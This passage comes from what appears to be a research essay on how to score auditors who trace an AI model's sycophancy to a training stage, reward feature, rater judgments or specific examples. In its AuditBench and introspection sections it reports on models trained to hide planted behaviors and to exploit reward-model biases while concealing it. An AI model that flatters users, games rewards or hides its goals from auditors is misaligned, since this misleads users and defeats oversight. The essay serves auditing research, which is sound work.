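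The least specific answer, which blames preference training as a whole, gets the top score, and it would for any model. Skipping preference training returns the model to its SFT checkpoint, so by definition it removes the entire rise in sycophancy. A narrower repair can at best match that, unless it pushes sycophancy below the SFT model's rate, and a scorer would normally cap the credit at 100. An auditor could therefore earn full marks by naming the training stage in which sycophancy rose, without learning why it rose.

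Subtracting the cost of the repair corrects this. Preference training also raised helpfulness by 15 points, and a repair that loses some of that gain should lose credit:

$$\text{credit} = 100\left(\frac{\text{fall in sycophancy}}{20} - w\,\frac{\text{helpfulness lost}}{15}\right).$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the lost helpfulness matters.

| Answer | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
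| Preference training | 100 | 50 | 0 | −100 |
| The reward favors agreement | 85 | 78 | 72 | 58 |
| Raters chose agreement | 80 | 77 | 73 | 67 |
| Raters chose agreement about the user's own work | 60 | 57 | 53 | 47 |

The stage ranks first if $w$ is below 0.17, the reward feature if $w$ is between 0.17 and 0.75, and the class if $w$ is higher. The own-work answer never beats the class, because both repairs lose one point of helpfulness and relabeling the whole class removes more sycophancy. No experiment can determine the right weight. A company building a tool for checking medical claims might accept a large loss of general helpfulness to remove sycophancy, while one building a writing assistant might not. The scorer should set $w$ before seeing the answers, because a small change in $w$ could change which answer ranks first.

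The scorer must also choose a repair for each answer. "Preference training" gets zero at $w = 1$ because the assumed repair is to skip the stage, but a developer who heard that answer might collect better labels instead. When the data is redundant, a correct list of examples may get no credit because removing them changes nothing.

Noise is a serious problem for close comparisons. Suppose, as before, that sycophancy varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, which is worth 5 points of credit. At $w = 1$, the class earns only 1.7 more points of credit than the reward feature, while the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7. It would take about 70 runs of each version for the 1.7-point difference to reach twice its standard error, even if helpfulness scores had no noise. A benchmark could avoid repeating some of these runs by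 retraining once for each standard answer and matching auditors' reports to the stored results, but an unexpected answer would still need new runs.

### Guess limits, penalties and stated confidence

All three rules are easier to exploit if an auditor can submit many answers and keep the best. Sheshadri and colleagues allow their auditing agent ten guesses per run. They run it 16 times for each model and tool, which makes the success rate more precise but doesn't offset the advantage of having ten guesses. If the key were one of 23 equally plausible reward features, ten different random guesses would include it 43% of the time, compared with 4% for a single guess.

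A sensible limit on the number of guesses depends on how much work a wrong one creates for the person using the report. *Inquest* treats five files as its practical target because an engineer could realistically open that many. Checking a proposed cause of sycophancy may take a training run, so one or two guesses seem more reasonable. If a benchmark allows more, it can require them to be ranked and divide the credit by the rank of the first correct one, so that a correct answer in third place earns a third of the credit.

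Penalties discourage guessing within a single answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A penalty of 4 points, which *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses to test question-answering products, sets the threshold at 80%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so a guess is always worth making.

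A coarse answer is a partial "I don't know", and its credit works in the same way. Suppose an auditor is sure of the stage and could also name a class. If the stage alone scores $s$, the right class $r$ and a wrong class $u$, naming a class pays when the auditor's confidence in it exceeds

$$\frac{s-u}{r-u}.$$

With the hierarchical scores of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.40, the threshold is only 25%. To raise it to 75%, the scorer would have to lower the score for a wrong class to −0.40, which is less than the zero an auditor gets for giving no answer. A developer who acts on the wrong class will relabel the wrong data, which is a reason for the penalty even though it seems harsh for a partly true answer.

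*Why RAGs Hallucinate* did not tell the products it tested about the penalty, in order to measure how they normally behave. But a benchmark for auditors should state its penalties, since an auditor cannot choose the right level of detail without knowing how much a mistake lowers its score. Even then, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

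An auditor who states a confidence at each level doesn't have to choose a single level. The auditor might be 95% sure of preference training, 60% sure of the agreement class and 30% sure of the own-work subclass. Confidence cannot rise as the claims get more specific, because the subclass cannot be responsible unless the class that contains it is. The Brier score assigns a penalty of $(1-c)^2$ to a true claim made with confidence $c$ and $c^2$ to a false one. The expected penalty is lowest when $c$ equals the real chance of being right, so overconfidence and underconfidence both increase it.

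An auditor can be well calibrated without being skilled at auditing. If preference training is the correct answer for 80% of the models in a benchmark, an auditor with no access to the models can name it every time with 80% confidence. That auditor is perfectly calibrated and receives an average penalty of 0.16. An auditor who investigates, names the right stage 95% of the time and states 95% confidence receives an average penalty of 0.0475, and credit should be based on this 70% reduction.

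An auditor who declines to make a claim may still have a useful suspicion. *I-CALM* (2026) asks models that answer "I don't know" to add their best guess and their confidence in it. An audit report could likewise list the auditor's suspicions and confidence in each, with penalties only for wrong claims.

### How software researchers score files, functions and lines

Fault localization, the task of finding the code responsible for a bug, has the same problem of levels. The tool gets a bug report and a code repository, and the answer key is usually the code that a developer changed to fix the bug. Researchers mostly report each level separately rather than combine the scores. *LocAgent*, for example, reports that its best version placed every relevant file in its top five for 94% of bugs, but every relevant function in its top ten for only 77%. A single average would hide that gap. It could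 also hide a change in the ranking, since Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *MM-IssueLoc* that different kinds of system led at the two levels.

Separate scores also show where an investigation went wrong. *RGFL* sorted failed repairs by whether the tool had missed the file, the function or similar element, the line, or only the repair itself. It then supplied the true answer at each level to estimate how many more repairs would succeed. An auditing benchmark could similarly tell an auditor that preference training was responsible and check whether the auditor then found the class. An auditor who succeeds only with this help needs to improve at comparing training stages rather than reading labels.

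Software research can also measure how useful each level is, because running a test suite takes far less compute than retraining a model. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, gave a model correct locations of increasing precision for 500 bugs. It repaired 3.6% with no location, 56.2% with the right file, 59.0% with the right functions or similar elements as well, and 59.8% with the exact lines added. The model saw no code when it had no location, so much of the first jump came from being able to read the program. These figures alone therefore don't justify giving nearly all the credit for the file.

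In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) tested agents that could search the whole repository. On the same 500 bugs, one agent repaired 73.4% without help. Naming the right file added 0.8 percentage points, naming the right function or other symbol added 2.8, and describing the cause of the bug without its location added 4.4. The description and the symbol together added 6.6. On a set of larger bugs, however, the description added slightly less than the symbol, and combining them brought no further gain. These results give some reason to award credit for explaining why the listed examples produce sycophancy, separate from the credit for the list.

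Detailed answer keys can also reject answers that work. When Shi and colleagues compared successful repairs of the same bug by the same model, the repairs changed different files in about 10% of cases and different lines in about 40%. A key based on one developer's fix will therefore reject many more working answers if it specifies lines than if it specifies only files. Lists of training examples probably have the same problem, since many different sets of pairs could teach a model the same habit. A list that doesn't match the key should still earn credit if it passes a retraining test.

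## How the scoring level changes which methods look best

An auditor can only name causes that their access lets them see. Someone who can only chat with a model cannot list preference pairs, and someone who has only the preference data cannot measure what the reward model scores highly. The level of the answer key therefore determines which kinds of access help an auditor score well.

### What each kind of access can reach

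| Access | Most specific answer within reach | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation alone | A guess from general knowledge | Almost everything about the training run |
| Weights of the finished model | Hints about what fine-tuning taught | The stage that taught it |
| Weights from every stage | Training stage and, for DPO, the implied reward feature | The data responsible |
| Reward model | Reward feature | The labels behind the feature, and any contribution from SFT |
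| Preference data | Class of rater judgments | Whether those judgments changed the model |
| Training gradients, which require both weights and data | Ranked list of training examples | Proof that changing the examples changes the behavior |

Conversation can establish that a model is sycophantic, but it rarely shows why. User sampling, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's messages, is a partial exception. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to praise Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. When the models wrote as users, they often claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the kind of user featured in the training data. An auditing agent with an automated version of this tool found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, but it rarely found the behavior through ordinary conversation. Sycophancy learned from many thousands of varied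 preference pairs may not leave such an obvious clue.

Access to a finished model's weights reveals more, but still not much about causes. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviors. They tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Over 100 questions, the model described 16 of the 52 behaviors with the add-on and 2 without it. It never mentioned that it was optimizing for reward model scores, which was the aim behind all of them. The method would therefore score 31% if graded on listing the behaviors and zero if graded on identifying the underlying aim.

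Auditors who also have an earlier version of the model can compare the two and infer what changed, which *Diff Mining* (2026) calls model diffing. To name a training stage as the cause, they need checkpoints from before and after it. Yang and colleagues stress that they could not have made their benchmark comparisons or scored datasets with only the final weights.

Researchers can use preference data to predict the effects of a training stage before running it. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, predicted how DPO would change the values of OLMo 3 7B from the preference data and the model's activations on it. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes, though the study concerned values in general rather than sycophancy.

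An auditor usually needs several kinds of access to give a specific answer. According to Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, Goodfire's researchers needed the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations to debug preference training. It is therefore hard to compare success rates from audits with different access. For example, the investigator agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found a model's hidden goal with the help of data analysis and interpretability tools, which an agent limited to conversation would not have.

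### Four auditors and one model

Suppose four auditors investigate the running example. The answer key is the 1,200 labels that favor agreeing with a user's error.

Auditor A has no access and answers "RLHF". Auditor B examines the reward model and reports that it rewards agreement. The scorer converts B's report into a set of labels by selecting every pair in which the preferred response activates the agreement feature much more strongly than the rejected one. That gives 3,000 pairs, including 1,080 of the 1,200 in the key.

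Auditor C reads the preference data and reports that raters preferred praise of the user's work. This description fits 1,500 pairs. In 900 of them, the praise endorsed an error, so those pairs are in the key. In the other 600, the work deserved the praise. Auditor D ranks the pairs by influence and submits the top 1,200. Of these, 720 are in the key, including 90 of the top 100.

| Level | Measure | A | B | C | D |
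|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Names preference training | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reward feature | Names agreement | No answer | Pass | No answer | No answer |
| Class of rater judgments | F1 for all pairs selected | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Training examples | Correct pairs among the first 100 | 6 | 36 | 60 | 90 |

Only D ranks its pairs, so for the other auditors, the last row shows the average result they would get if the scorer drew 100 of their pairs at random.

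B, C and D each come first in one row, but all four auditors pass the stage row. A passes it without investigating anything. B, C and D pass it because they searched only preference data and could not have named another stage. If SFT had caused most of the sycophancy, all four would have named the wrong stage.

C's lead over D on the full list also depends as much on how many pairs D selected as on how well either method works. For both methods, 60% of the selected pairs are correct, but C selects 1,500 pairs and D selects 1,200. If the scorer cut C's selection to 1,200 pairs at random, 720 of them would be correct on average, and C's F1 would fall to D's 0.60. D would overtake C if it selected 300 more pairs and more than 180 of them were correct.

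A retraining test ranks the methods in the exact reverse of their order on the first 100 pairs. In the earlier experiments on this model, relabeling removed about one point of sycophancy for every 75 labels in the key. If relabeling pairs outside the key has no effect on sycophancy, acting on B's answer removes 14.4 points, C's removes 12 and D's removes 9.6. Acting on A's answer by skipping preference training removes all 20.

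The order reverses when the repairs are compared by their side effects. Skipping preference training lowers helpfulness by 15 points. B's repair reverses 1,920 labels that did not favor an error, compared with 600 for C and 480 for D. In many of B's extra pairs the user was probably right, so reversing them could teach the assistant to contradict users who are correct. A developer who can check only 100 labels by hand should prefer D's answer, and one who wants to screen the next batch of preference data should prefer C's.

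A scored poorly below the stage level partly because it gave so little detail. The research on sycophancy is public, so an auditor with no access could have added that the reward model rewards agreement because raters chose agreement over correction in mixed pairs. That answer would pass at the reward level, and applying it to the data would select almost exactly the labels in the key, for a higher F1 than C's. Of the four levels, only the numbered list requires information that nobody could guess. The no-access baseline therefore has to be measured separately at each level, and the benchmark needs models in which the reward feature and the class of judgments are not the usual ones.

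### Rankings that reverse in practice

The same kind of reversal occurs in research on teams of AI agents. When a team fails at a task, a developer wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Each step belongs to one agent, so naming the agent is less specific than naming the step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had experts annotate 184 failure logs and then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake. GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly decided which half of the log contained the mistake.

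The results below are for automatically generated teams, when GPT-4o also had the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 24.0% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% |

Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent, but it was worse than random guessing for finding the step. The 13-point gap between the first two methods at the step level amounts to about 16 of the 126 logs of this type, so it is probably not due to chance.

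Zhang and colleagues also gave credit for near misses on 58 logs from a hand-built team. Reading one step at a time did better when an answer could be off by one step (14.7% against 12.1%), but reading the whole log did better when it could be off by two (19.8% against 16.4%) or five (43.1% against 33.6%). The first two gaps come to two logs or fewer, so the exact point where the order changes means little, but the gap at five steps is larger.

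Combining the methods also helped. When GPT-4o first read the whole log to choose an agent and then checked only that agent's steps one at a time, it found the right step 12.3% of the time, up from 7.9%, and was as good at finding the agent as before. An auditor of sycophancy could similarly use a class description to narrow the data, then rank only the pairs that fit it.

Later methods are much more accurate. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, report finding the right step in 34.5% of the hand-built team's logs. They attribute many earlier failures to the way a mistake's consequences can look worse than the mistake itself. A wrong click may seem harmless while the failed attempts to recover from it are conspicuous, so a method that judges each step separately tends to pick a step after the mistake. An auditor who looks for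 the strongest sign of sycophancy could likewise stop at the reward model and miss the labels that shaped it.

Some methods in this field look skillful until researchers compare them with a simple rule. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a published method that scored 0.151 on a test where always blaming the first step scored 0.159. Other published systems beat such rules by up to 3.2 times, so the test can detect real skill. In audits for the cause of sycophancy, the equivalent rule is to always answer "RLHF".

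Rankings of data attribution methods can reverse even when the scoring level stays the same. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method placed in its top $N$. They compared two gradient-based methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%.

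BM25, a simple word-matching method, did well throughout because the documents about each fact shared distinctive terms. It would probably do much worse on sycophancy, since agreement with an error can be worded in almost any way. The effect of repetition is more worrying for auditors, because hundreds or thousands of pairs may teach a model to agree, but it may be fixable. Yu and colleagues changed how the methods compute gradients and counted only the highest-scoring words or word fragments in each document, and the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

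Methods that appear equally good can also rank the training data very differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared methods based on gradients, internal states and surface similarity, which earlier work had found to perform about equally well on practical tasks. The methods' rankings of the full training data had little in common, so they would look equivalent on a benchmark that scored only practical results but not on one that scored the rankings. The choice of practical task also matters, since *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that no single method was best across selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts.

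### AuditBench

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues announced in March 2026, shows how much scoring rules matter for auditing tools. Its 56 models fall into four groups, depending on how the researchers planted the behavior and how they trained the model not to confess it. The researchers compared 13 tool configurations and counted a run as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses captured the planted behavior. In the March results, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with conversation alone and more than 50% with the best tools, which use a second model to generate many varied prompts. The figures of 35.5% and 58.0% given earlier come from the revised paper, for which the researchers corrected faulty training data for some models and reran the experiments.

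The agent's instructions are to aim for nearly the maximum number of guesses, if the evidence supports that many, and to describe each behavior as narrowly as possible. This suits the scoring rule, which doesn't penalize wrong guesses and uses a classifier that rejects vague ones. Under a rule that allowed only one guess or penalized mistakes, the agent would need different instructions, and the tools might rank differently.

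Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. In one test, a model read a tool's output and made ten guesses about the planted behavior. In another, a classifier checked whether at least 10% of the individual outputs were strong evidence of that behavior. Tools that produced good evidence in these tests often failed to help the agent. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text completion tool, the agent never used it. Reports from another tool clearly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy and missed the planted behavior.

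Some tools lowered the agent's success rate. One of them, which steers the target model's activations toward honesty, often led models to admit to faults they did not have. On one group of models, the agent's success rate was 11 percentage points lower with this tool than with conversation alone. A benchmark for finding causes could miss a similar problem if it scored an influence ranking directly, because the person or agent reading the ranking might draw the wrong conclusion from it.

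The choice of target models also affects how useful the tools appear. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested only the hardest group would conclude that the tools add almost nothing to conversation alone.

AuditBench scores agents on whether they identify a model's behavior, so an agent that reports that a model flatters users gets full credit even if it doesn't know why the model does so. An agent that discovered that the model had been fine-tuned on invented documents, but didn't mention flattery, would get no credit. A tool's success rate on AuditBench is therefore weak evidence of whether it can trace a behavior to a training stage, a reward feature or a set of labels.

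No published benchmark seems to score auditors on the cause of sycophancy at each level. Yang and colleagues come closest in subject matter, tracing sycophancy to stages and datasets, but they do not score auditors. Min and colleagues score detectors against planted sycophantic labels, but only at the level of examples. One obstacle is that natural training data has no answer key, which *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also gives as its reason for using planted examples.

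### Rules for reporting results

The four auditors show why researchers should choose the level before they see any answers. Suppose four methods are equally good, and luck alone decides which one comes first at each of four levels. A given method has a 25% chance of coming first at a level chosen in advance, but its chance of coming first at one or more of the four levels is $1 - 0.75^4$, or 68%. A researcher who can choose the level afterward can therefore present most methods as the best. Researchers should also fix the length of a list and the number of guesses in advance, because choosing them afterward gives the same freedom.

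Researchers should also specify the conditions for including a model in the benchmark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two conditions before testing its method on smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. A model had to show its planted behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the increase over the original model's rate had to be above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of 13 models qualified. Without such a check, an auditor could lose points for missing a behavior that a model barely has. For sycophancy, researchers should also specify which kind they mean, because Yao and colleagues found that deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving in to later pushback have different origins.

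Results should cover every level, even if only one decides the winner. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark for failures in teams of agents, does this by reporting accuracy for the agent, the exact step and a range of nearby steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that these measures can diverge, because an answer can name the right agent but the wrong step. For sycophancy, each score should appear beside the no-access baseline for that level and a statement of what the auditor could see. Otherwise, readers might credit B's method for a score that came from B's access to the reward model.

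To compare auditors who answer at different levels, we also have to translate their answers to a common level. The obvious one is the set of training examples that each answer selects, but the score can depend heavily on the translation rule. B's answer earned an F1 of 0.51 because the scorer counted only pairs with a large difference in the agreement feature. If the scorer had counted every pair in which raters chose the more agreeable response, the F1 would have been 0.32.

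Translating a list into a description takes more judgment. A reader could look through D's first 100 pairs, notice that 90 reward agreement with an error, and describe the class that way. Applied to all the data, that description could score close to 1.0, above C's 0.67 and the 0.60 for D's list. But part of the credit would belong to the reader. A fair benchmark would give every auditor's list to the same reader and publish the scores before and after translation. It would use new preference pairs for the second score, so that a description scores well only if it applies beyond the list it came from.
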